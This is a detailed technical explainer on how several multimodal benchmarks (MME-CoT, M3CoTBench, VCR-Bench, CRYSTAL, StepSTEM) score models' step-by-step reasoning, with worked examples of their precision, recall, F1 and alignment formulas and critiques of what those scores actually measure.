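| Reasonable | The step isn't in the annotations, but it is valid, contradicts nothing in them and doesn't point away from the correct answer | Counts as correct |
| Wrong | The step is invalid or contradicts the annotations | Counts as incorrect |
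| N/A | The step is background | Not scored |

Precision is then

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{N_{\text{match}} + N_{\text{reasonable}}}{N_{\text{match}} + N_{\text{reasonable}} + N_{\text{wrong}}}$$

Precision counts steps judged "Reasonable" as correct, so it measures correctness rather than overlap with the reference list. Suppose a response contains three of five reference steps, each as one step, and one error. Its precision is 3/4, its recall 3/5 and its F1 0.67. If the model adds six correct remarks that aren't on the list, precision rises to 9/10, recall stays at 3/5 and F1 rises to 0.72, even though the extra remarks may not have helped solve the problem.

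The published precision prompt has no slot for the image, so GPT-4o checks visual steps against the annotators' text, including the reference captions. A false claim about a part of the image that the annotators didn't describe contradicts nothing in that text, so a judge that follows the prompt can accept it as reasonable.

The two prompts run separately, so their verdicts on the same response can also conflict. In one example, the question is which of two dishes is healthier, and a reference step describes the second dish as chicken. QVQ-72B, an open model that the Qwen team trained to reason at length, described it as roasted potatoes. GPT-4o accepted all five of QVQ's scored steps, including the one about potatoes, but found only three of the four reference steps, presumably because the chicken was missing.

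### The triangle problem step by step

GPT-4o divided Qwen2-VL-7B's solution to the triangle problem into ten steps:

| Step | Type | Scored for precision |
|---|---|---|
| Use the property of similar triangles to find DE | Background | No |
| The corresponding sides are proportional | Inference | Yes |
| DE/AB = EF/BC | Inference | Yes |
| EF = 3, BC = 15 and AB = 45 | Background | No |
| DE/45 = 3/15 | Inference | Yes |
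| DE/45 = 1/5 | Inference | Yes |
| 5 × DE = 45 × 1 | Inference | Yes |
| DE = 45/5 | Inference | Yes |
| DE = 9 | Inference | Yes |
| The length of DE is 9 and the answer is D | Inference | Yes |

GPT-4o accepted all eight scored steps, for a precision of 8/8, and found all five reference steps, for a recall of 5/5. Some of the text counted only towards recall. The sentence with the three lengths is background, so it doesn't affect precision, but it supplies the lengths that the visual reference step requires. The similarity of the triangles appears in GPT-4o's list only as a premise, so it wasn't judged as a separate step, but it still matched a reference step.

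QVQ-72B also arrived at 9, by a longer route. GPT-4o counted 19 scored steps and accepted 18. They include:

- three visual steps: FE is 3, BC is 15 and AB is 45, and angle C is a right angle
- a setup: the sides are proportional, angle F is also a right angle, D, E and F form a triangle with EF = 3, lines run from A to C and from A to E, DE is x, and DE/AB = DF/AC = EF/BC
- a detour: another way may be needed, the Pythagorean theorem gives AC, AC = 30√2, and the same ratios hold
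- the solution: 3/15 = 1/5, x = 9, DE = 9, and the answer is D.

QVQ repeatedly called the small triangle ADE, although its corners are D, E and F. GPT-4o matched four of the five reference steps to the response but not the similarity of ABC and DEF, probably because of the wrong name. The error lowered precision much less than recall. Five of the scored steps rely on a triangle ADE or on a line from A to E, which neither triangle has. GPT-4o rejected only one step in the response, so it must have accepted at least four of these five.

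For these two responses alone, F1 is 1.00 for Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.87 for QVQ. QVQ scores lower mostly because of the missing reference step. With full recall, its F1 would have been 0.97 despite the rejected step.

### The 2025 results by type of step

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models and used GPT-4o to judge every chain, including its own. The table shows scores for six of the models, in percent. Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Mulberry is a small open reasoning model.

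| Model | Precision | Visual precision | Inference precision | Recall | Visual recall | Inference recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 (sample) | 92.0 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 49.3 | 62.9 | 47.9 | 64.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.4 | 73.3 | 81.4 | 51.2 | 64.3 | 49.9 | 64.0 |
| QVQ-72B | 80.2 | 73.9 | 77.5 | 50.5 | 60.1 | 48.9 | 62.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 77.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 44.2 | 57.1 | 42.2 | 56.2 |
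| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.6 | 61.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 46.6 | 30.5 | 42.1 |
| Mulberry | 59.1 | 74.1 | 53.8 | 17.8 | 26.5 | 17.1 | 27.4 |

The F1 column follows directly from the average precision and recall. For GPT-4o,

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times 85.4 \times 51.2}{85.4 + 51.2} \approx 64.0$$

Calculating F1 this way, from average precision and recall, can give a higher score than averaging the F1 of each question, but never a lower one. The score is higher when the ratio of precision to recall differs between questions. Suppose a model has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2 on one question, and the reverse on another. Its F1 is 0.33 on both, but its average precision and recall are both 0.6, which gives an F1 of 0.6.

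Jiang and colleagues name Kimi k1.5 as the best model for reasoning quality, but it leads GPT-4o by only 0.2 points. They had limited access to Kimi and tested it on 150 questions. Only the 115 reasoning questions among these had reference steps. Covering every reference step instead of none on one of those 115 would raise Kimi's average recall by almost 0.9 points, so the two models are better treated as tied.

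Even the strongest models left out about half of the reference steps. They covered the visual steps more often than the inferences, but their own visual steps were less precise. This may be because they describe a lot of the image, which captures the reference details but also produces mistakes.

Comparing models' precision within a column is safer than comparing visual with inference precision. In a single response, overall precision must lie between the visual and inference values, because it pools the two kinds of step. Yet GPT-4o's average overall precision of 85.4 is above both its visual and inference averages. This could happen if responses without visual steps, such as Qwen2-VL-7B's triangle solution, were counted as zeros in the visual average. Jiang and colleagues explain how they handled missing step types for recall but not for precision.

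The overall F1 also averages over large differences between subjects. GPT-4o scored 83.3 on questions about text in images but only 27.2 on logic puzzles, where QVQ scored 44.6.

Training Qwen2-VL-72B to reason produced QVQ and raised precision by 2.9 points and recall by 6.3. Jiang and colleagues credit reflection, in which a model goes back over its earlier steps. But the training also made the responses longer, and a longer response has more chances to state a reference step.

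### Correct steps that don't help

Precision gives full credit to a true remark that has nothing to do with the question. To measure this separately, MME-CoT reports a relevance rate. GPT-4o divides the response into steps again and marks a step as relevant if at least 75% of its content works towards a solution, whether or not it is correct. Jiang and colleagues then rescale the share of relevant steps, r, to make the differences between models larger:

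$$\text{Relevance rate} = \frac{r - 0.8}{1 - 0.8}$$

When the share of relevant steps is converted to a relevance rate, a share of 1 stays at 1, a share of 0.9 becomes 0.5, and anything below 0.8 becomes negative. In answering a question about how many puppies in two photographs are sticking out their tongues, GPT-4o also described the orange blanket and the purple background, and six of its eight steps counted as relevant. That share of 0.75 would give a relevance rate of −0.25.

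Rescaling makes the published gaps in relevance rate larger. GPT-4o scores 92.0% and QVQ 83.7%, but before rescaling the figures are 98.4% and 96.7%. QVQ's irrelevant steps were mostly visual, and its relevance rate was 63.9% for visual steps and 95.1% for inferences. The relevance rate does not affect F1.

### Correct steps that aren't on the list

The medical benchmark M3CoTBench, presented at ICLR 2026, and the video benchmark VCR-Bench both adapt the two prompts and change the formula for precision.

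M3CoTBench defines precision and recall by the overlap between the response and the reference. With R as the set of steps in the response and A as the best-fitting reference list,

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|}$$

A correct step that isn't on the list lowers precision because it lies outside the overlap. In VCR-Bench, Qi and colleagues divide the number of correct steps by the total number of correct and incorrect steps. They exclude a step as irrelevant if it isn't in the reference or if the reference can't settle whether it is correct.

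Suppose a response has eight steps, of which four are on the reference list, three are correct but not on the list, and one is wrong. The formulas give three different results:

| Benchmark | The three unlisted steps | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| MME-CoT | Count as correct | 7/8 ≈ 0.88 |
| M3CoTBench | Lower precision | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| VCR-Bench | Drop out of the calculation | 4/5 = 0.80 |

The published prompts don't fully agree with these formulas. In VCR-Bench, GPT-4o must count an unlisted step as matched if it is valid and helps solve the problem, which could bring the score back to 7/8. The M3CoTBench prompt drops the "Reasonable" verdict but keeps the check for reasonableness. GPT-4o therefore has no verdict for a step that passes the check but isn't on the list, and the score depends on whether it chooses "Match", "Wrong" or "N/A".

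The two benchmarks also apply different standards for a match. In M3CoTBench, the type of examination and the main conclusion must strictly match the reference, so two kinds of MRI sequence count as different examinations. Visual features and additional analysis only need to agree with most of the reference. VCR-Bench keeps MME-CoT's rule that every detail must match, and also requires the timing of events to match. It limits its list of steps to 35. For all these reasons, 60% precision in one benchmark isn't equivalent to 60% in another.

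### Results for medical images

M3CoTBench tested 18 models, including the specialised medical models Lingshu and LLaVA-Med. The most recent, such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Qwen3-VL family, date from 2025.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy when writing steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 | 60.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-30B | 63.3 | 61.0 | 62.2 | 55.5 |
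| GPT-4.1 | 58.3 | 63.4 | 60.8 | 58.1 |
| Lingshu-32B | 65.7 | 53.8 | 59.2 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B | 56.1 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 51.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B | 52.7 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.2 | 48.3 | 55.1 | 58.3 |
| LLaVA-Med | 36.3 | 26.3 | 30.5 | 29.3 |

GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy of the 18 models, but its F1 was no better than Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B's, which was almost 12 points less accurate. M3CoTBench reports that GPT-5 often gave only an answer, even when the prompt required steps, and that this lowered its recall.

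The response times suggest that GPT-5 did reasoning that it didn't show. It took 24 seconds per question when the prompt required only an answer and 27 seconds when it required steps. GPT-4.1 took 2 and 12 seconds, respectively. If GPT-5 worked through the problem before writing anything, its low recall reflects how much of its reasoning it showed more than how it reached the answer.

The Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, which are trained to reason before answering, had a higher F1 than the Instruct versions. M3CoTBench attributes this to better coverage of the reference steps. That fits the 8B models, where recall rose from 57.8 to 59.9. But for the 30B models, recall fell from 62.5 to 61.0, so the improvement in F1 came entirely from precision.

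Specialised medical training didn't reliably help. Lingshu-32B had the highest precision of all 18 models, but general models such as GPT-4.1 covered more of the reference steps and gave more correct answers.

Asking for steps can also change the answers. Fifteen of the 18 models were less accurate when they had to write out their reasoning. For example, Qwen3-VL-Instruct-30B was asked whether a blood cell was a lymphocyte, and it correctly answered "false" when prompted for the answer alone. When it had to reason step by step, it described a round nucleus and no granules and concluded that the cell was a lymphocyte. According to the reference steps, the nucleus has two lobes and the cell is full of granules. A step score therefore describes how a model behaves when prompted for steps, which may not be how it performs best.

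M3CoTBench adds two measures that use the steps. Efficiency is the number of correct steps per second. LLaVA-Med had the highest efficiency, 0.35, despite having the lowest F1, because it took only about 2.5 seconds per question. Consistency measures whether a model goes through the same types of step in the same order on similar questions. It doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest consistency, 85.2%, and GPT-5 the lowest, 65.4%.

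### Results for video

One VCR-Bench question asks how many explosions occur in a video. The reference steps list one at 77 seconds, one at 449 seconds, and a total of two. OpenAI's o1 reported explosions at 66, 75 and 452 seconds and answered three. GPT-4o, the judge, accepted the second and third times because they were within three seconds of the reference, and rejected the first time and the total. Precision was therefore 2/4 and recall 2/3. Even if there really was an explosion at 66 seconds, GPT-4o would have had to reject it, because it treats the reference list as complete.

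Precision can also include steps that make no claim about the video. In another example, Qwen2.5-VL-72B was asked when a man makes several baskets. Its response began with three instructions to itself, such as to look for moments when the player is shooting, and GPT-4o counted all three as correct logical deductions. The model got both the start and end times wrong. Its precision was 5/8, but without the three instructions it would have been 2/5. In a different response, GPT-4o classified a similar instruction, to watch the video carefully, as background and left it out of the score.

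Qi and colleagues report precision and recall separately for perception and reasoning steps:

| Model | Perception precision | Perception recall | Reasoning precision | Reasoning recall | Overall F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70.0 | 52.4 | 71.4 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 66.6 | 52.1 | 64.6 | 57.4 | 57.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.0 | 51.4 | 52.4 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 46.9 |
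| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.2 | 46.2 | 46.1 | 47.4 | 50.5 | 37.9 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 95.3 | 15.6 | 57.1 | 39.8 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | 98.4 | 6.9 | 61.3 | 26.1 | 21.2 | 33.0 |

Across all the models, the average F1 was 33.5 for perception and 42.5 for reasoning. Qi and colleagues conclude that extracting and understanding visual information is the main bottleneck, but the table supports a narrower conclusion. InternVideo2.5-8B and LLaVA-Video-72B scored low on perception because they wrote down few of the reference observations. Hardly any of the perception steps they did write were judged wrong, so they may have seen more than they reported. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which wrote fuller chains, had a higher F1 for perception than for reasoning.

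The very high precision values are also hard to interpret. If a response contains no perception steps that GPT-4o judges correct or incorrect, the formula divides zero by zero, and the result is whatever the scoring program assigns. A program that assigned 100% would give the highest perception precision to the models that describe the least.

Because precision is usually higher than recall, Qi and colleagues also conclude that models leave out steps more often than they get them wrong. This is plausible for models that write only one or two steps. But the formula excludes irrelevant steps from precision, while every missing reference step lowers recall, so part of the gap comes from the scoring.

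F1 and accuracy correlated at 0.89 across models, which Qi and colleagues take as evidence that the evaluation is valid. Some correlation would arise anyway, because the reference steps usually end with the answer. The agreement is also weaker for models with similar accuracy. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and LLaVA-Video-72B were 1.3 points apart in accuracy but 16.9 points apart in F1. Qi and colleagues attribute such differences to how well a model follows the instruction to write out its steps.

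## Matching steps by sentence similarity and order

Barrios and Jin's CRYSTAL benchmark (March 2026) scores reasoning chains without a judge model. It uses a sentence encoder to measure how similar each step of a chain is to each reference step, then counts the pairs that are similar enough. StepSTEM (April 2026) also measures similarity, but it keeps the steps in order, compares generated images as well as text, and adds a judge model's assessment of the whole chain.

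### Match F1

CRYSTAL's encoder for scoring, the open model all-distilroberta-v1, turns each step into a vector. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of a model's step p and a reference step r is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, e_p and e_r:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p, r) = \frac{e_p \cdot e_r}{\lVert e_p \rVert \, \lVert e_r \rVert}$$

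Identical sentences have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones usually come out near 0. The program can pair two steps if their similarity reaches 0.35, and each step can belong to only one pair. For a chain of n steps, a reference list of g steps and m pairs, the scores are

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{m}{n}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{m}{g}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2m}{n + g}$$

CRYSTAL calculates F1 for each question and then averages, whereas MME-CoT calculates it from the average precision and recall.

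The pairing is greedy, which means that the program fixes one pair at a time and never goes back. In the usual version of greedy matching, it starts with the most similar pair. The table applies this to the triangle problem from MME-CoT, with made-up similarities and a chain that gets the length of DE wrong:

| Step in the chain | "BC is 15, AB is 45, EF is 3" | "ABC and DEF are similar" | "DE/AB = EF/BC" | "DE is 9" |
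|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The triangles have the same shape" | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| "Their sides are in proportion" | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| "DE is 6" | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.83 |

The program pairs "DE is 6" with "DE is 9", then the step about shape with the one about similarity. The step about proportions stays unmatched because its similarity scores with the two remaining reference steps are only 0.30 and 0.33. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57.

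Pairing the step about shape with the proportion (0.38) and the step about proportions with the similarity of the triangles (0.52) would match all three steps and raise F1 to 0.86. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best overall assignment, would produce this pairing, and it takes almost no time on lists this short.

The match between "DE is 6" and "DE is 9" is a more serious problem. An encoder measures whether two sentences are about the same thing, and a wrong number barely changes that. A published chain from MiniCPM-v2.6-8B is a more extreme example. The problem gives a triangle ABC with AD = BD = CD and a 40° angle at C, and asks for the angle at A, which is 90°. The model claimed that triangle ABD is equilateral because two of its sides are equal, concluded that its angles are 60°, and then used a regular hexagon to justify an answer of 60°.

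Barrios and Jin call this a complete failure with fabricated reasoning, but all three steps matched, so precision was 1.0. The F1 was low (0.214) only because the reference list has 25 steps. Three true steps would have received the same scores if they had matched.

CRYSTAL's precision therefore measures topical overlap with the reference. LLaVA-v1.6-7B had a precision of 0.961 across the benchmark but answered 24.66% of the questions correctly. In MME-CoT, by contrast, a judge that follows the prompt must reject a step whose value contradicts the annotations.

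### Are the models cherry-picking?

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models and found that precision was 1.2 to 5.3 times as high as recall in 19 of them. They call this "cherry-picking", meaning that a model writes a few safe steps and leaves out the rest of the reasoning.

One-to-one matching puts a limit on recall that has nothing to do with the quality of the steps. A chain of n steps can match at most n reference steps, so

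$$\text{Recall} \le \min\left(1, \frac{n}{g}\right)$$

The last column of the table shows an estimate of this ceiling for each of six models, which is the average number of steps in the model's chains divided by 11.6, the average number of steps in a reference list.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | F1 | Precision | Recall | Steps per chain | Approximate recall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99 | 0.612 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 5.29 | 0.456 |
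| GPT-5-mini | 55.59 | 0.773 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 7.57 | 0.653 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 37.61 | 0.432 | 0.895 | 0.325 | 3.75 | 0.323 |
| Gemma3-4B | 28.65 | 0.618 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 5.72 | 0.493 |
| MiniCPM-v2.6-8B | 25.54 | 0.215 | 0.709 | 0.134 | 1.31 | 0.113 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.66 | 0.512 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 3.94 | 0.340 |

Every recall in the table is slightly above its ceiling. This can't happen on a single question, but average recall can exceed a ceiling computed from average lengths. Suppose a model writes five steps on each of two questions, which have 5 and 15 reference steps. Its recall can reach 1 on the first and 0.33 on the second, for an average of 0.67, while the ratio of the average lengths is only 0.50. The ceiling is a rough guide, but it shows that these models got about as much recall as chains of their length allow.

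An exact relation holds for each question that has at least one match. Dividing the formula for precision by the one for recall cancels m:

$$\frac{\text{Precision}}{\text{Recall}} = \frac{g}{n}$$

Precision is higher than recall whenever the chain has fewer steps than the reference list, whatever the steps are about. The finding that 19 of 20 models cherry-pick is therefore close to a finding that they write shorter lists than the reference. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, fits this pattern. It wrote 17.10 steps per question, more than the reference average, and its recall (0.765) exceeded its precision (0.701).

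Length also explains much of the ranking by F1. Barrios and Jin emphasise that GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all 20 models but came eighth in F1, while GPT-5-mini came first. Even if every step matched, their average lengths would limit GPT-5 to an F1 of about 0.63 and GPT-5-mini to about 0.79. This difference of 0.16 is the same as the difference between their published scores.

Recall can't distinguish a short chain that is incomplete from one that is concise. One question, based on a table of planets' volumes and composition, is whether the smallest planet is made mainly of rock. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrote that the smallest planet is Mercury and that Mercury is made mainly of rock. These two steps settle the question, but against ten reference steps they have a recall of 0.2 and an F1 of 0.33. On the geometry problem with 31 reference steps, which is about how the shaded areas of three squares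 compare, Qwen3-VL-32B's solution also had the highest recall possible for its number of steps, 6/31.

The ceiling also weakens Barrios and Jin's arguments for the length of their lists. Gemini achieved high recall by writing more steps than the average list contains, which lowers precision. If a model writes seventeen steps and the reference list has twelve, its precision can't exceed 0.71, even if all seventeen are correct and useful.

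High precision and low recall together show only that a chain was short and on topic. If a chain has n steps, m of them matched, and the reference list has g steps, with n less than g, then recall is m/g and can be at most n/g. Dividing recall by that ceiling gives m/n, which is the precision. The near-perfect precision of short chains, such as GPT-5.2 Instant's 0.974 with 4.64 steps, is therefore also not separate evidence that the models left out necessary steps.

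Barrios and Jin also note that the pattern holds across seven model families and all sizes, and suspect that training rewards answers more than transparent reasoning. A simpler explanation is the difference between the prompts. The prompt for the tested models tells them to analyse the image silently, keep their internal reasoning to themselves and list enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler". The published prompt for drafting the references describes 15–20 items as typical. A model that follows its prompt will therefore usually write a shorter list than the reference.

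Some models probably leave out steps they needed. The four steps LLaVA gives per question rarely show where its wrong answers came from. To demonstrate cherry-picking, an evaluator would have to either mark the reference steps the answer depends on and count how many are missing, or ask every model for the same number of steps.

### The order of the steps

Match F1 ignores order, so a shuffled chain gets the same score as the original. Ordered Match F1 adds a penalty for steps that appear in a different order from the reference.

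The penalty uses the longest increasing subsequence. Take the matched steps in the order in which the model wrote them, and write down each one's position in the reference list. Suppose the positions are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The longest selection that keeps rising from left to right has three numbers, for example 2, 3, 5. Dividing by the number of matched steps gives a ratio of 3/5 = 0.6. The score is then

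$$\text{Ordered F1} = F1 \times (0.7 + 0.3 \times \text{ratio})$$

GPT-5-mini's average F1 of 0.773 and average order ratio of 0.560 give a score of 0.773 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.560) = 0.671, and the published score is 0.670. The order penalty is always less than 30% of F1. For example, five matched steps in exactly reversed order have a ratio of 1/5, which makes the score 24% lower than F1.

Barrios and Jin report that no model with an F1 above 0.66 kept more than 60% of its matched steps in order. GPT-5-mini kept 56.0%, Qwen3-VL-32B 58.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 58.4%. They conclude that models retrieve relevant steps but fail to organise them into coherent chains. Weak models kept a larger share in order. InternVL3.5-1B, for example, kept 80.7%, but it writes only 2.51 steps per question, and Barrios and Jin point out that two or three steps are easy to keep in order.

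They don't compare the ratios with those expected by chance, which also depend on the number of steps. If the matched steps were in random order, the average ratio would be 0.75 for two steps, 0.67 for three, 0.56 for five and 0.50 for seven. GPT-5-mini has about seven matched steps per question, so its ratio of 0.560 is only a little higher than random order would give.

Kendall's tau, the other measure that Barrios and Jin tried, supports this. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is the share of step pairs that appear in the same order as in the reference, and a random order averages 0.5 however many steps there are. GPT-5-mini scored 0.586. Barrios and Jin preferred the longest increasing subsequence because it puts a wider gap between GPT-5-mini and InternVL3.5-1B, 0.247 instead of 0.165. Part of the wider gap comes from the difference in length.

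It is hard to believe that GPT-5-mini writes its steps in nearly random order. The reference order is a more likely cause, because many steps have no natural order. One CRYSTAL question asks which trade would give two boys the lunch they want. Its first four reference steps are:

1. Joey wants broccoli.
2. Darell wants tomatoes.
3. Joey has tomatoes.
4. Darell has broccoli.

These facts could come in any of 24 orders without affecting the argument. A model that deals with Joey first and Darell second writes them in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and gets a ratio of 0.75. The later steps reject options A, B and C, and their order doesn't matter either.

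The way CRYSTAL builds its lists makes this worse. When the program orders the pooled steps, it follows what Barrios and Jin call hard dependencies, such as identifying an object before counting it, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the order from the previous drafting round. The order of independent steps therefore depends partly on how they happened to be drafted, but Ordered Match F1 penalises a model as much for departing from that order as for breaking a real dependency.

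Crossed matches can also lower the ratio. In the puzzle about Anna's turns, four reference steps use almost the same words to describe her left turns at the second, third, fifth and sixth crossings. Even if a chain lists the turns correctly, the matching could pair its third turn with the reference step for the sixth.

The order of some steps does matter. In another CRYSTAL problem, the solver must find angles of 140° and 80° before subtracting one from the other. A fairer measure would check only such dependencies. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that their measure doesn't model them, so the ratios are weak evidence that the chains are disordered.

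### Aligning text steps in StepSTEM

StepSTEM has 283 graduate-level problems, including 111 in engineering and 94 in physics. According to *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces*, experts kept only problems whose image is essential or makes the solution much simpler. The reference solutions average 4.0 text steps and 3.3 image steps. An image step is a picture the model must produce as part of its reasoning, such as a force diagram.

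To compare text steps, StepSTEM uses the attention weights of Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model. These weights measure how strongly the network draws on one token (a word or part of a word) when processing another. StepSTEM combines them across all layers into one matrix. For each token in reference step i, it takes the largest weight on any token in the model's step j. If the reference step has K tokens and these largest weights are a_1 to a_K, the similarity of the two steps is their average:

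$$M[i,j] = \frac{a_1 + a_2 + \dots + a_K}{K}$$

Like cosine similarity, this measures relatedness rather than truth, so a sentence that contradicts the reference could receive as much attention as one that agrees with it.

StepSTEM then looks for the best alignment in which no two pairs cross. If reference step 1 goes with the model's step 2, reference step 2 can only go with step 3 or later. The alignment may skip steps on either side. A computer can find the alignment with the highest total similarity by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for the first few steps and extends the solution one step at a time. With D[i,j] as the best total for the first i reference steps and the first j steps of the chain, and D = 0 where either is empty,

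$$D[i,j] = \max\bigl(D[i-1,j],\; D[i,j-1],\; D[i-1,j-1] + M[i,j]\bigr)$$

The first two options skip a step, and the third pairs two steps. Here is a small example with invented similarities:

| | Model's step 1 | Model's step 2 | Model's step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference step 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Reference step 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Reference step 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Filling in D row by row gives

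| | Up to step 1 | Up to step 2 | Up to step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to reference 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Up to reference 2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Up to reference 3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The best total is 1.7, from pairing reference step 1 with the model's step 2 (0.8) and reference step 3 with the model's step 3 (0.9). The 0.7 in the second row is left out because that pair would cross the first pair.

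StepSTEM's text score is the average similarity of the matched pairs, here 1.7/2 = 0.85. Without the rule against crossing, all three reference steps would have a partner and the average would be 2.4/3 = 0.80, so writing two steps in the "wrong" order raised the model's score. Skipped steps don't count in the average, so a chain of one excellent step can outscore a complete solution, which is the opposite weakness to that of CRYSTAL's recall.

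An earlier paper on alignment, *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors* (2024), handles skipped steps differently. It aligns students' solutions with a reference to find where they went wrong, and subtracts a fixed penalty for every gap. In the example above, with a penalty of 0.1 per skipped step, the same two pairs still score highest, with 1.7 − 0.2 = 1.5. With a penalty of 0.2, they drop to 1.3, and pairing the steps in sequence scores higher, with 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.4, although two of those pairs are poor matches. The penalty therefore needs careful tuning.

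*The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) also uses a gap penalty when comparing solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. It reports the average alignment score and the share of reference steps covered separately, so a reader can notice when a high average comes from one good match and coverage is low.

### Images, the global judge and the combined score

For image steps, the encoder ResNet-50 turns the regions experts marked in each reference image into vectors. A program slides a window across every image the model generated and keeps the highest similarity for each reference step. The coverage C is the average of these highest similarities.

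A model could exploit this by producing one generic diagram that vaguely resembles everything. StepSTEM therefore calculates D_img, the number of different generated images that serve as best matches divided by the number of reference image steps, and sets

$$S_{\text{image}} = C \times \bigl(1 - 0.2\,(1 - D_{\text{img}})\bigr)$$

If one picture is the best match for all three reference steps and C is 0.60, then D_img is 1/3 and the score is 0.52. The score is still 87% of C, so the penalty for a generic picture is mild.

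The text and image scores form a local score, weighted by how many reference steps are text and how many are images. For the global score, Qwen3.5-9B acts as a judge. It receives the whole response and marks each essential point of the reference as covered or missing, regardless of order. StepSTEM combines the two with a root mean square:

$$S_{\text{fused}} = \sqrt{\frac{S_{\text{local}}^2 + S_{\text{global}}^2}{2}}$$

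This average is closer to the higher of its two inputs, whereas F1, which is a harmonic mean, is closer to the lower. With a local score of 0.4 and a global score of 0.8, the fused score is 0.63, and the harmonic mean would be 0.53.

StepSTEM repeats the calculation for each reference solution and keeps the highest score. In one problem, models had to find the angular momentum of two rotating masses. GPT-5.4, working with a separate image generator, scored 0.65, and its closest match was a solution that treats each mass separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, and its closest match was a solution that uses the inertia tensor. Both got the right answer. If StepSTEM had only one of these solutions, a valid chain would have scored lower because of its method. But only 72 of the 283 problems have a second solution, and 14 have a third.

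### Results for StepSTEM

The table shows results for six models from 2025 and early 2026, in percent. Accuracy covers the 269 problems with a written answer. The fused score for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image is an estimate from its local and global scores.

| Model | Accuracy | Fused | Local text | Local image | Global text | Global image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.3 | 38.1 | 66.1 | 0 | 71.5 | 0 |
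| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 61.4 | 0 | 75.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 + GPT-Image | 33.2 | 71.5 | 57.7 | 61.8 | 74.5 | 88.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 15.6 | ≈ 67 | 58.6 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 78.6 |
| Bagel | 4.8 | 47.4 | 30.6 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.4 | 41.0 | 24.2 | 53.2 | 38.7 | 19.2 |

The two most accurate models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, have the lowest fused scores in the table. They can only write text, so they get zero for every image step, and image steps make up about 45% of the reference. Janus-Pro, an open model that also generates images, solved one of 269 problems but had a higher fused score than either. On the 30 mathematics problems, Janus-Pro solved none and had a fused score of 49.5, while Qwen3.5-122B solved 77% and scored 40.5.

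*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* calls this a fundamental limitation of models that can't draw. That is a fair description of what they can produce, but the fused score mixes drawing ability with reasoning quality. Combining only the text scores in the same way gives about 69 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, 67 for GPT-5.4 and 42 for Bagel. This ranking is much closer to their ranking by accuracy.

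The local image score hardly separates the models that generate images. Janus-Pro is only nine points behind GPT-5.4 on this measure, but 69 points behind when a judge looks for the relevant content in the images. The encoder's features probably capture the fact that both images are diagrams, but not much of what the diagrams mean.

*Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* cites the link between process scores and correct answers as evidence that the scores are valid. Gemini 3.1 Pro's fused score, for instance, was 42.9 when its answer was right and 35.3 when it was wrong. Part of this link comes from the judge's instructions. The text prompt describes the judge as generous and instructs it to treat a clearly correct final derivation as evidence for steps the model omitted, and to favor "covered" when in doubt. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the global text score was 26 points higher on correct answers,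 but the local text score, which doesn't use this prompt, was only 8 points higher.

### Similarity or a judge?

The schemes differ in what they cost to run and in what they accept as a match:

| | CRYSTAL | StepSTEM | MME-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per chain | Encode each step once | Compare every pair of text steps with a 9-billion-parameter model, encode images, run a judge | Two GPT-4o prompts |
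| Same score on a second run | Yes, with the same software | Mostly, with an open judge at temperature 0 | Not guaranteed |
| One sentence that covers three reference steps | One match | One local pair, but the judge can credit all three | Up to three matches |
| Right kind of step, wrong number | Can match | Can match locally; the judge should reject it | Should not match |
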